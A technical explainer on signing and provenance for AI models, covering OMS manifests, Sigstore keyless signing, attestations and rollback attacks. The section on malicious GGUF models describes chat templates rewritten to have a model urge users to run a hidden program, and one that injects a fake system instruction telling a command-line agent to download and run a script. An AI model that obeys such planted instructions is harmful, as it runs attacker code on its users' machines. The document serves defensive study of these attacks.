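# Signed manifests, verified namespaces and build provenance for AI models, datasets and agents

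## What signatures, names and provenance records can each establish

AI models are distributed much as open-source software is. A laboratory trains a model and posts the files on a public site, and other people download them, adapt them and build products with them. Most of the data is weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, and the rest is settings and small helper files. The people who download a model have usually never dealt with the people who trained it. They pick a name from a search page and assume they are getting the right files.

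Supply-chain security is the part of computer security that aims to replace that assumption with evidence. In this field, an artifact is any published digital object, such as a model, a dataset, a software package or a component for an AI agent. A producer makes the artifact, and a consumer downloads it and decides whether to use it. The consumer wants to know who produced the artifact and what went into it, and three kinds of evidence help answer those questions. A signed manifest lists the artifact's files with a fingerprint of each. Proof of control over a name shows that the publisher holds the account or domain under which the artifact appears. A provenance record describes the process and inputs used to make the artifact. None of the three shows that an artifact is safe to run, though people often read them that way.

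### The route of one open model

Suppose a laboratory makes a model and calls it Heron-8B. It gathers text from the web into a dataset. It writes training code, which relies on dozens of open-source libraries, and runs that code on rented machines. It saves the weights together with a chat template, a small program that arranges each conversation into the exact text the model reads. Then it uploads everything to a hub, a site such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes models. A volunteer downloads Heron-8B, quantizes it (stores each weight in fewer bits) so that it fits on a laptop, and uploads the smaller version under their own account. Finally, a developer downloads the volunteer's file and puts it inside an agent, a program that lets the model run commands and use tools.

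Attackers can interfere at points all along this route. *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, by Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, adapts a map of eight lettered attack points in software to open models. In their version, training replaces the software build, and the hub replaces the package registry.

| Point | Attack | What it could look like for Heron-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A | Submit an unauthorised change | A contributor slips a harmful edit into the training code |
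| B | Compromise the source repository | An intruder takes over the server that holds the code |
| C | Train from modified source | The training job runs code that differs from the code in the repository |
| D | Use a compromised dependency | Poisoned web pages enter the dataset, or a tampered library enters the training software |
| E | Compromise the training process | Someone with access to the machines alters the run or the saved weights |
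| F | Upload a modified model | Someone with a stolen login replaces the files on the laboratory's account |
| G | Compromise the hub | An intruder at the hub serves different files from the ones the laboratory uploaded |
| H | Use a compromised model | The developer picks an impostor with a similar name |

The volunteer's conversion is better treated as a second pass through the same map than as a step with its own letter. In this pass, Heron-8B is a dependency (D), the conversion takes the place of training (E), and a new upload follows (F). *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry body Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), likewise treats anyone who makes a derived model as both a consumer and a producer, with the duties of both.

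Several of these attacks happened in 2026. At point H, a new Hugging Face account published a model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" in November, according to research by the security firm JFrog reported in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The name suggests a tuned version of Meta's Llama, but the files were a program for stealing passwords and keys. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions an attack at point G, in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face itself earlier in the year. Such a break-in puts attackers where the files are stored, whether or not they touch any.

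*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes attacks at the conversion stage. A scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. All five used GGUF, the usual file format for quantized models on personal computers. An account named Mir2k had appended a Windows remote-control program to two model files, after the last block of weights, where model-loading software stops reading. On 26 November, the account rewrote the chat templates so that the model would open every answer with a command that unpacks the hidden program, in the hope that users would paste and run it. A second account, timdedid, targeted agents. When a trigger phrase appears, its template inserts a fake system instruction for an agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

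The scan looked only for tampered templates and hidden bytes in one file format, so its count of five in 3.27 million is a minimum for the number of malicious models on the hub, not an estimate of the total.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

All three kinds of evidence rest on cryptographic hash functions. A hash function takes a string of bytes of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, the most common choice, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same input always gives the same digest, and even the slightest change gives an unrelated one. For example, the SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Some different files must share a digest, because there are more possible files than digests, but a good hash function makes such files infeasible to find. For SHA-256, the best general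 search takes about 2^128 attempts to find any such pair, and about 2^256 to find a second file that matches a given one. In practice, a digest therefore identifies one exact sequence of bytes.

A digest makes it possible to recognise a file without having it. After Hugging Face had disabled the five repositories, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that one of the malicious files was still available from Ollama, another service that distributes models for home use. Without downloading the model, the outlet's staff requested its manifest from Ollama and found that the SHA-256 digest listed for the model file matched the one in Düzgün's analysis.

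The match was informative only because Düzgün had already analyzed the file. A digest alone doesn't show whether a file is safe or malicious. The consumer must also get the digest through a trustworthy channel, since an attacker who can replace a file on a web page can usually replace the digest printed next to it.

Digital signatures deal with that second problem. The signer generates a key pair: a private key sk, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key pk, which anyone may have. To sign a message m, the signer computes

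σ = Sign(sk, H(m))

and publishes σ, the signature, alongside m. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, describes this order of work for the signing system Sigstore: hash the content first, then sign the short digest. The consumer hashes the received file and runs Verify(pk, H(m), σ), which returns accept or reject. Without sk, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes for a new file. An attacker who swaps the file therefore gains nothing by swapping the digest too.

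*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a format for signing all the files of a model with one signature, and states that successful verification confirms a model as "untampered and authentic". This is right only for a consumer who already knows whose public key it is. Verification itself proves only that someone who had the private key signed this digest. The signer may have stolen the key. The signer also may not be the model's maker, because anyone can download Heron-8B and sign it with their own key.

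A bare signature has another weakness, which is that nobody can read its meaning off it. Did the signer make the file, test it, or approve it for release? According to SLSA's *Software attestations*, documentation from a project on build provenance, signer and verifier have to settle the meaning between themselves and need a new set of keys for each further meaning. An attestation removes the guesswork by putting the meaning in writing. It consists of a subject (which artifact), a predicate (what the signer asserts about it) and a signature over both. (Hardware engineers use the same word for a processor's signed report on the program it is running, which is a different thing.)

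The common written form is the in-toto statement. For Heron-8B it might look like this, with invented and shortened digests:

```
{
  "_type": "(in-toto statement, version 1)",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "heron-8b.safetensors",
      "digest": { "sha256": "7be1..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "(schema for training records)",
  "predicate": {
    "trainingCode": "sha256:40c9...",
    "dataset": "sha256:d1f7..."
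  }
}
```

An in-toto attestation consists of a statement inside an envelope that holds the signature. The *Statement layer specification* requires software to match subjects purely by digest and makes the name field optional. An attestation therefore still applies after a file is renamed or re-uploaded, provided its bytes are unchanged, but it doesn't verify the name on the download page. The specification also allows a subject to list digests from several hash functions and counts a match on any one of them, so the producer and consumer must agree on which functions are acceptable. If the consumer's software still accepts a broken function such as MD5, an attacker who can get the producer to sign one of two colliding files can later substitute the other.

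### The claimant model

If a signature shows only who made a statement, someone still has to decide whether to believe it. The *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Trillian, a program for running public logs, defines four roles in this process. A claimant makes a claim, and a believer relies on it to do something that would be a mistake if the claim were false. A verifier can check the claim, and an arbiter responds if the check fails. The claim must be falsifiable, and the claimant must sign it so that they can't disown it later. When the stakes are low and the claimant is reputable, the believer may act first and leave the checking to others. Waiting for the check makes more sense as the possible loss grows.

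Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* uses the example of a fictional phone maker that signs a manifest for each software update. The manifest contains only a hash and a version number, but the guide identifies three claims in it: that the update has this hash, that no other update has this version number, and that the update works correctly and has no known attack vectors. The maker's own security team can check the first two, but checking the third requires an outside company that analyses the update for malware. The third claim also doesn't appear in the manifest, which is hard to reconcile with Trillian's requirement that anyone should be able to derive the claim from the signed statement alone. Readers of signatures often make the same mistake by inferring the third claim from a valid signature over a hash.

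CoSAI recommends the claimant model for machine learning and sorts the claims into three kinds, each ending with the words "as attested by identity A":

- An integrity claim ties a model to a digest. The laboratory attests that the Heron-8B weights have the digest 7be1...
- A provenance claim ties a model to a process and its inputs. The laboratory attests that it produced those weights by running training code 40c9... on dataset d1f7...
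- A generic property claim attributes some other property to the model. A testing company attests that the weights with digest 7be1... scored 71% on a named benchmark.

Claims about a model differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone with the file can recompute its digest, and anyone with the benchmark and enough computing power can rerun a test. Hardly anyone can rerun the training of a large model, and few producers would hand over the dataset, so the consumer usually has to trust whoever signed the provenance claim.

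In CoSAI's account, the consumer first uses the claimant's identity to decide whether its claims are worth believing, then validates the signature. If the signature is valid, the consumer can believe the contents. A claimant who turns out to have lied loses trust for the future. This is sensible, but the reason to believe the contents comes entirely from the initial judgement about the claimant, and the penalty works only if somebody discovers the lie.

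CoSAI also overstates the protection when it says that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model. A malicious hub can delete the signature, and a consumer who accepts unsigned models will not notice. It can also serve an old version that has a known flaw but a valid signature. Signing eliminates the risk only for consumers who require a signature, know which identity to expect and check that the version is current.

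### Integrity, authenticity, provenance and safety

Integrity, authenticity, accurate provenance and safety are easy to confuse, but an artifact can have any one of them and lack another. It has integrity if its bytes are the ones a reference digest identifies. It is authentic if the party it appears to come from issued it. Its provenance is accurate if the recorded process and inputs produced it. It is safe for a given use if that use does no harm.

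The fake Llama model lacked authenticity because a stranger had issued it under a name that suggested a well-known family of models. It could still have integrity, since every byte could reach its victims unaltered.

The best-known case of malware with a genuine signature comes from ordinary software, in a compression package called XZ Utils that most Linux systems include. In March 2024 Andres Freund traced slow logins and odd error messages on his test systems to a backdoor in XZ. *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma* (Walton, 2024) quotes his announcement. Part of the backdoor was in the release archives that users download but not in the public source code. In *xz backdoor*, Lasse Collin, the original author of XZ, writing as Larhzu, states that his co-maintainer Jia Tan had created and signed both bad releases. Anyone who checked the signatures correctly learned who had issued the releases,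 but still installed a backdoor. Provenance failed as well as safety, because the archives were not the packaged copies of the public source that users took them to be.

Model conversion allows the same trick. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) consider a converter who starts from honest weights, plants a backdoor during quantization and signs the result. The signature is as valid as an honest converter's. It shows where the file came from, but not whether it is faithful to the original model. The converter is usually not the party that signed the original, so no signature connects the two files. Liu and Tsai also consider an honest conversion of malicious weights, where the file is dangerous even though it is correctly described as the quantized form of those weights.

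Attackers have published malicious packages with valid provenance. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of one package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, all with valid provenance. A month later, Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

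Harmless models without signatures or provenance records are far more common than harmful ones that have them. For example, a hobbyist may upload a harmless model with no signature and no record of its training, so nobody can establish who made it or from what. A missing signature or training record is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence of malice.

### Which evidence answers which question

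A signed manifest and proof of control over a name each give partial evidence of who produced an artifact. The manifest ties exact bytes to a key, and the name proof ties a publisher to an account or domain that the consumer may recognise. Strictly, both identify the issuer, who may not be the producer. CoSAI lists as a benefit of signing that if a producer signs everything, others cannot pass off their own models as that producer's work. But a signature does not prevent others from signing that producer's model and presenting it as their own.

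Only a provenance record describes what went into a model, dataset or agent. A manifest can list every file of Heron-8B and still omit the dataset used to train it.

Signatures, names and provenance records protect against attacks at different points on the map. A manifest signed at upload exposes later changes at the hub (G) and replacement by someone who has stolen the login but not the signing key (F). It does not expose changes made before signing. CoSAI warns that an insider can tamper with a model between the end of training and publication, so it recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. Proof of control over a name helps against impostors (H) if the consumer already knows the right name. A provenance record can reveal that a job ran the wrong code (C) or used an input with a known bad digest (D). It also makes tampering with the training run (E) harder if the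 tamperer can't reach the system that writes the record. It offers little protection against a harmful change accepted into the producer's own repository (A and B), because the record will correctly show that the model came from that repository.

A provenance record is also a signed claim. Before believing its list of what went into an artifact, the consumer has to ask who signed it and whether that party was in a position to know.

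## Signed manifests for artifacts made of many files

A model such as Heron-8B is a directory of files that only work together. Suppose the directory holds three files. `heron-8b.safetensors` contains the weights, `config.json` describes the shape of the network, and `tokenizer_config.json` contains the chat template and the settings for splitting text into the units the model reads. The laboratory could sign each file, pack all three into an archive and sign that, or sign a manifest that lists them.

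Signing each file separately lets an attacker combine files from different releases. If the laboratory finds a flaw in its chat template and releases new weights with a corrected template, an attacker can offer the new weights with the old template, and every signature will pass. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as a reason not to sign files one by one. A signed archive prevents mixing, but a consumer who needs one file has to download and hash the whole archive. A hash function can process the archive piece by piece, so Red Hat is mistaken in saying that checking it requires loading all of it into memory.

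With a signed manifest, one signature covers the exact combination of files, and the files stay separate. CoSAI recommends this partly because consumers can check only the files they use, which helps when a hub offers the same weights in several formats. After any change, the laboratory has to sign a new manifest, but it only has to rehash the file that changed.

### How OMS builds a signature

CoSAI recommends the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, which the Open Source Security Foundation published in June 2025. Sigstore maintains a software package for it called model-signing.

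The software first computes a digest dᵢ = H(fᵢ) for each file fᵢ. The default hash function is SHA-256, according to Sigstore's package documentation, *model_signing.hashing*. For very large files, the signer can instead hash 1 GB shards, so that a machine with many processor cores can work on several at once. This makes the manifest longer, because every shard needs its own entry. By default, the software skips Git's own bookkeeping files.

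Next, the software puts the entries in a canonical form, which includes a fixed order. Two computers may list the same directory in different orders, and without this step they would produce different manifests for identical models. From the ordered list, the software computes a root digest:

R = H(d₁ ‖ d₂ ‖ … ‖ dₙ)

The symbol ‖ means joining the digests end to end. R is a short identifier for the whole model, so a provenance record can use R instead of repeating the list of files.

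The software then writes an in-toto statement, the form of attestation that Heron-8B's training record used above. For the three files it might look like this, again with invented and shortened digests:

```
{
  "_type": "(in-toto statement, version 1)",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "heron-8b",
      "digest": { "sha256": "b46d..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "(OMS signature, version 1.0)",
  "predicate": {
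    "serialization": {
      "method": "files",
      "hash_type": "sha256",
      "ignore_paths": [".git", ".gitattributes"]
    },
    "resources": [
      { "name": "config.json",           "digest": "e93a..." },
      { "name": "heron-8b.safetensors",  "digest": "7be1..." },
      { "name": "tokenizer_config.json", "digest": "5c02..." }
    ]
  }
}
```

The subject of the signed statement is the root digest, and the predicate holds the list of files. Sigstore's *model_signing* puts the list there, but the package description, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), makes every file a separate subject. This difference matters to anyone writing software to look up attestations, because when the subject is the root digest, someone who has only the weights file can't find the statement from that file's digest.

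To sign the statement, the software uses DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), a small wrapper that holds a payload, its type and a signature. The signature doesn't cover the payload alone. It covers a string built from the type t and the exact bytes b of the payload:

PAE(t, b) = "DSSEv1" ‖ len(t) ‖ t ‖ len(b) ‖ b

Single spaces separate the parts, and the signature is σ = Sign(sk, H(PAE(t, b))). Including the type t stops an attacker from passing off a signed payload of one kind as another. Because the signature covers exact bytes, the consumer's software can check it before interpreting the payload, and differences in how programs format the same data can't make a valid signature fail.

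Finally, the software stores the envelope in a bundle with the material needed to check it. This material is a public key, a chain of certificates or, for Sigstore's "keyless" method, a short-lived certificate and an entry from a public log. The bundle is a detached signature, a separate file distributed with the model and often called `model.sig`. CoSAI prefers this to a signature inside the model file because embedding signatures would require developers to adapt every model format.

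### What verification reports

To verify Heron-8B, the consumer gives the software the directory, the bundle and the expected signer's key or identity. The software checks the signature on the envelope and reads the signed list. Then it hashes the files on disk with the same settings and compares the results with the list. Sigstore rightly provides no default for the expected signer, since an attacker can put their own key in a valid bundle.

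By default, the directory must match the signed list exactly, so verification fails if someone adds a file. Sigstore's *Releases*, the change notes for the package, describes an option in version 1.1.0 that ignores files not on the list. This amounts to partial verification, since an added file no longer causes a failure.

| Change to the Heron-8B directory | Strict verification | Partial verification |
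|---|---|---|
| None | Passes | Passes |
| One byte of `config.json` changes | Fails, because the digest is no longer e93a... | Fails for the same reason |
| Someone deletes `config.json` | Fails, because a listed file is missing | Fails for the same reason |
| Someone adds `chat_template.jinja` | Fails, because the file is not on the list | Passes |
| Someone changes `config.json` and edits the list to match | Fails, because the signature doesn't fit the edited list | Fails for the same reason |

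Partial verification is convenient when a directory contains logs or notes added since the download. But if the consumer's loading software uses a separate template file in preference to the one inside `tokenizer_config.json`, an attacker who adds one can change how the model behaves without changing any signed file. A consumer who needs partial verification can avoid this by copying only the files listed in the manifest to an empty directory and loading the model from there.

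Producers can open a similar gap by telling the software to skip certain paths when they sign. Since version 1.1.0, the bundle records those paths, and the verifying software skips them too. Skipping a README file does no harm, but if a producer skips the chat template, anyone can replace it and verification will still pass. Consumers should therefore read the list of ignored paths.

Error messages can also mislead. Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model, deleted `config.json`, and got the error "Signature mismatch". The signature was still valid, but the directory no longer matched the signed list of files. Version 1.1.0 reports the cause in more detail. Version 1.0 had a far more serious bug that could make the command-line tool report success and return a success exit code after verification had failed. An automated system relying on that code could have accepted a tampered model.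 Sigstore fixed the bug in version 1.0.1. It helps to test automatic verification by changing a byte in a signed model and confirming that the system rejects it.

### What hashing costs

Hashing time grows in proportion to the size of the model, and Sigstore expects hashing to be the slowest part of both signing and verifying. In *Sentry*, signing a payload with one digest took about 9 milliseconds, but hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function. Saving the same model to disk took 34 seconds.

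*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that verifying a 100 GB model with SHA-256 on a CPU takes several minutes, and that verifying 10,000 models of 50 GB each takes 50 to 100 hours. The second estimate implies a speed of 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, which would verify the 100 GB model in only 36 to 72 seconds. Even several minutes is tolerable after a download, since 100 GB takes over 13 minutes to arrive on a gigabit connection. The delay matters more to a company that wants to recheck a model every time one of its servers loads it.

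Sentry moves the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU), where the weights have to go anyway. It splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and thousands of threads hash blocks at the same time. Then it joins neighbouring digests in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one digest remains. For four blocks, the result is

H( H(d₁ ‖ d₂) ‖ H(d₃ ‖ d₄) )

This structure is called a Merkle tree. A GPU may scatter a model's layers across its memory. Copying them into one continuous block before hashing needs as much extra memory as the model takes up, 8.6 GB for GPT2-XL. Hashing the layers in place needs only 54 MB extra and was faster in most tests.

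The headline speed-up of 269 times over the CPU is for GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA3. With SHA-256, the OMS default, the gain on the same GPU was smaller, between 1.1 and 30 times depending on the model and memory layout, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. On the A100, a data-centre GPU, it reached 52 times for GPT2-XL.

The comparison also somewhat overstates the GPU's advantage. The CPU baseline hashed the data sequentially on a 64-core machine, so part of the gain comes from working in parallel, which a CPU can also do. The model-signing package already offers parallel hashing on CPUs through shards and through BLAKE3, a hash function that spreads its work over many cores. *Sentry* doesn't compare the GPU with either of these, and it doesn't test any model above 1.6 billion parameters, a small size today.

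Sentry's model digest covers the weights in GPU memory, not the configuration or the chat template. It could supplement an OMS manifest, but a consumer who relied on it alone would miss an attack through the template.

For datasets, Sentry uses a different construction, because training programs shuffle the samples and often mix samples from several providers. It hashes each sample xᵢ and adds the results:

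D = Σ h(xᵢ) mod q

Here q is a fixed number that keeps the total from growing. Addition gives the same total in any order, so the software can keep a running total for each provider as the training program reads the samples, then compare it with the provider's signed total at the end. With batches of 32 samples, authentication took 13% of the data-processing time for a set of images and 5% for a set of text, compared with 41% and 76% on a CPU. The drawback is that the totals are complete only after the training program has read every sample, so by the time a mismatch appears, the model has already trained on the altered data.

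Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs are more concerned with what happens after the check. If a CPU verifies the weights and then sends them to a GPU, an attacker with access to memory can alter them in between. Their design hashes the weights on the GPU instead, loading and hashing one chunk at a time if the model is larger than the GPU's memory. They state that this cuts the time for a typical 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, which is plausible. They also mention a figure of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but this can hold only for data already on the GPU, because moving one gigabyte there takes about 31 milliseconds at the 32 GB per second they give for the link between the processors.

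Much of the promised protection depends on Intel TDX Connect, a hardware feature that would extend a protected area of the CPU to the GPU. The paper lists it as a future capability. The sample loading code also reads the file twice, once to hash it and once to load it, so an attacker who can write to the disk can change the file between the two reads. The design is meant to prevent this attack. Consumers can use existing tools to shorten the time between verification and loading, and CoSAI advises them to verify right after download and again just before loading.

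### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Signed models carry a "Signed" badge, and users can download the bundle and check it with the model-signing package. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so the signature doesn't expose tampering during or soon after training.

The signer isn't always the producer. NVIDIA's example of a model with the badge is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, so the consumer relies on NVIDIA to ensure that the copy matches what Meta released.

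NVIDIA's instructions also have a weakness, because they tell users to download NVIDIA's certificate from the same online service that supplies the models. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and verification would still succeed for a new user who followed the instructions. Users who had saved the certificate earlier, or who got it through another channel, would notice.

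IBM signs its Granite models, though its *Signature verification* page calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. The instructions specify the exact identity that must have signed the model. Granite is available on Hugging Face. A hub needs no special support for detached signatures because they can be uploaded like any other file.

Support from the hubs would still help, because most people never run a separate verification command. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that when version 1.0 of the package appeared in April 2025, hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face gave no indication that an upload matched what its producer had trained. Google (2025) planned to build the package into hub uploads. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* names both hubs as candidates and proposes that a hub verify signatures when a model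 arrives and show the result on the model's page. A model that arrives unsigned could be signed during the upload.

When a hub checks a laboratory's signature, consumers can detect changes made to the files since the laboratory signed them, whereas a signature first made at upload can only reveal changes made after that point. A badge should therefore show who signed the files and at what stage.

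Companies can also automate the check themselves. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that validates models inside Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines.

### A break-in at the hub

After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, consumers need to know whether any model they downloaded had been altered. They can check this themselves if the producer signed the model. If an intruder had changed Heron-8B's weights or template, strict verification would fail for any consumer who requires the laboratory's signature.

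After a break-in at the hub, consumers of unsigned models have to rely on the hub's own investigation, unless they saved a digest beforehand or can get one from the producer. An independent signature is most useful in this situation, because the intruder may have had access to the hub's records.

The benefit depends on where the signing key is kept. If a hub signs uploads with a key on its own servers, an intruder who alters a model may also be able to sign it. Signing doesn't prevent the other harms of a break-in, such as the theft of passwords or private models.

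### An old version with a valid signature

Suppose Heron-8B version 1 has a chat template that leaks parts of earlier conversations, and version 2 fixes the leak. An attacker who controls the hub or the connection to it sends the version 1 files with the version 1 signature to everyone who asks for the latest model. The signer's identity is correct and every digest matches, so verification passes. Security engineers call this a replay or rollback attack.

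The single signature prevents the attacker from combining the leaky template with the new weights, which they could do if the laboratory signed each file separately. They can still serve version 1, but only as a whole.

Nothing in the Heron-8B manifest above identifies it as version 1. OMS has an optional section for extra information, and NVIDIA gives the version as an example, but when the format was launched, Maruseac and colleagues described support for custom fields as still to come. A version number alone wouldn't show that the model is outdated, because a consumer would also have to know that version 2 exists. The signature date wouldn't show it either, since an old date is normal for a model that nobody has updated.

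The consumer needs a recent signed statement of which version is current. The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, provides one through a small signed file that expires after a short time and leads to the current release. An attacker can replay that file only until it expires. The consumer's software also records the highest version number it has received and rejects lower ones. A laboratory could publish a similar file for its models, with the root digest of the current version.

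A simpler defence is for the consumer to pin the root digest, which means recording the R of a version they have reviewed and accepting no other. The attacker then can't substitute an older version unnoticed. But pinning also blocks corrections until the consumer reviews the new version and updates the record, so somebody has to follow the laboratory's announcements.

### A publisher who arms the model later

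The attacker behind the malicious GGUF models of November 2026 was their publisher, the account Mir2k. It first planted a hidden remote-control program. Düzgün found that it armed the program only days later, by rewriting the models' chat templates to include an instruction to mention it.

The header of a GGUF file specifies where the weights end, and Mir2k hid the program beyond that point. In one model, Mir2k put about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that looked only at the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, compression removed the patterns that scanners use to recognise programs. The safetensors format prevents this trick because its loader rejects any file that the declared weights don't fill exactly.

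If Mir2k had signed both versions of each model with OMS, both would have passed every check. The digest covers the whole file, including bytes that loading software never reads, but a valid signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since the publisher signed it. A consumer who accepts anything Mir2k signs would have installed the armed version.

Pinning would have protected consumers better. A consumer who had pinned the earlier version would have rejected the update of 26 November and kept a version that contained no request to run the hidden program, but the program would still have been on their disk. A reviewer of the earlier version could have found it only by comparing the file's length with the range declared in the header.

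The layout of the files affects how much a consumer can learn from such an update. A GGUF file contains both the weights and the template, so a manifest shows one changed digest whether the publisher retrained the model or edited one line of the template. In a safetensors model, the template is usually in a separate file. After a template edit, the manifest would show identical weights and a new template, and a reviewer would know to read the few changed lines.

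## How a signing key is tied to a person, organisation or workflow

Anyone can generate a key pair and attach any name to it, so a consumer who has verified the signature on Heron-8B still has to find out whose key made it. How they do so differs among the three signing methods that OMS supports: bare keys, certificates and Sigstore's keyless signing.

### Bare keys and certificates

With a bare key, the laboratory publishes its public key and the consumer stores a copy, with no third party involved. The consumer needs a trustworthy way to get the key, both at first and whenever the laboratory changes it. This works better for two companies that already deal with each other than for a laboratory with a million users it doesn't know.

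A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party, and a certificate authority is a party that issues such statements. The laboratory can run its own authority. It keeps a root key offline, uses it to certify a release department, and lets the department certify the key of Alice, an engineer who publishes models. The consumer stores only the root certificate and checks each link:

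root → release department → Alice's key → manifest of Heron-8B

The authorities, the certificates and the rules for issuing and withdrawing them make up a public key infrastructure (PKI). Its main advantage is that the laboratory can replace Alice's key without contacting any consumer. The consumer must still get the root certificate safely and check the name at the end of the chain, because the same authority may certify people who have nothing to do with models. The example commands for "bring your own PKI" in Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures* therefore specify an expected identity as well as the chain.

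### Keyless signing, step by step

Keyless signing replaces the long-lived key with a login. The name is misleading, since there is a key, but it exists only for minutes. Sigstore runs two public services for this: Fulcio, a certificate authority, and Rekor, a transparency log, which is a public record that anyone can add to but nobody can edit unnoticed. In the sequence that Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes, Alice would sign Heron-8B like this:

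1. She logs in to a provider such as Google or GitHub. The provider returns an OIDC token, a short-lived credential that states who holds it. (OIDC, or OpenID Connect, is the standard behind many "sign in with Google" buttons.) An automated workflow gets its token from the service that runs it.
2. Her software generates a temporary key pair in memory.
3. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the key to Alice's identity and names the login provider. It also enters the certificate in a public log of certificates.
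4. The software signs the manifest with the private key.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, which records them and returns a signed timestamp.
6. The software discards the private key and stores the certificate, the signature and the evidence from the log in the bundle.

Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, the structure that Sentry uses for weights. To prove that an entry is in the log, Rekor only has to supply the neighbouring digests on the path from that entry to the root, which is about log₂ n digests for n entries, or about 30 for a billion.

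The certificate typically lasts about ten minutes, so it will have expired long before most consumers see it. Their software therefore doesn't ask whether the certificate is valid now. It checks that

t_start ≤ t_log ≤ t_end

where t_log is the time in the log's timestamp and the other two are the start and end of the certificate's life. It also checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the identity is the expected one, that the signature fits the manifest and that the entry is in the log.

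If all the checks pass, someone who could log in as Alice signed this manifest at that time. According to Sigstore's documentation, this doesn't show whether that person should have had access to the account.

### Why the consumer must name the expected signer

Fulcio issues a certificate to anyone with an account at a provider it accepts. An attacker can therefore tamper with Heron-8B, sign it under their own account and produce a fully valid bundle. A consumer who checks only that a valid signature exists will treat a signature from evil@hacker.com (Sigstore's example) the same as their own.

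Sigstore advises end users to decide on an instance, an identity provider and an identity before verifying. The instance matters because anyone can set up a copy of Sigstore, including one that certifies false names. The provider matters because an identity is a string of text whose meaning depends on who checked it. A careless provider, for example, may let anyone enter Alice's email address without proving that they control it. Checking the provider without the identity is not enough, because anyone can open a GitHub account.

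For Heron-8B, the consumer might require the public Sigstore instance, GitHub's service for automated jobs as the provider, and the identity `heron-lab/heron/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main`. This stands for one workflow file on one branch of the laboratory's repository. (Fulcio writes it as a full web address.)

Version 2.0 of Cosign, Sigstore's general signing tool, made the provider and identity compulsory when verifying a certificate. But it also accepts patterns in these fields, and in 2024 Sigstore's own quickstart filled both with `.*`, which matches anything. A user who copies that command into a production system again accepts every signer. A narrower pattern that accepts any name beginning with `heron-lab` will also accept `heron-lab-models`, an account that a stranger could register. Even a pattern limited to the right repository accepts every workflow on every branch,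 so anyone who can add a workflow there can produce an acceptable signature. Laboratories release models rarely enough that consumers can list exact identities instead of using patterns.

Verification software can't determine which identity a consumer should expect. SLSA names three ways to form that expectation. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of package registries, lists them as trust on first use, expectations defined by the producer, and expectations defined in source. Under trust on first use, the consumer records the identity behind the first download and afterwards rejects downloads signed by any other. This exposes a later change of signer, but if the first download was a fake, the consumer will keep trusting the impostor and reject the real laboratory.

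### Theft, revocation and staff who leave

| | Bare key | Organisation's own certificates | Keyless signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief needs | The private key | A certified private key, or the authority's own key | Control of the login account or workflow |
| How the producer responds | Tells every consumer to drop the key | Revokes the certificate, which helps consumers who check for revocations | Recovers the account and tells consumers which signatures to reject |
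| What happens when a signer leaves | The producer replaces the key if the leaver may have a copy | The authority revokes one certificate and the root stays the same | The organisation closes the account; a workflow's identity stays the same |
| What the signature reveals | Which artifacts the same key signed | The name in the certificate | An email address or workflow, in a permanent public record |

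CoSAI prefers short-lived certificates because an attacker who steals a long-lived key can sign malicious artifacts with it. It cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds as an example, but the attackers there inserted their code into the build, and SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. A certificate valid for only ten minutes would not have prevented that.

Keyless signing leaves no key to steal afterwards, so attackers target the signer's account instead. Sigstore recommends two-factor authentication for every account used for signing, but it cannot check through OIDC whether an account has it enabled. A workflow has no password, but an attacker who obtains its token can sign as that workflow.

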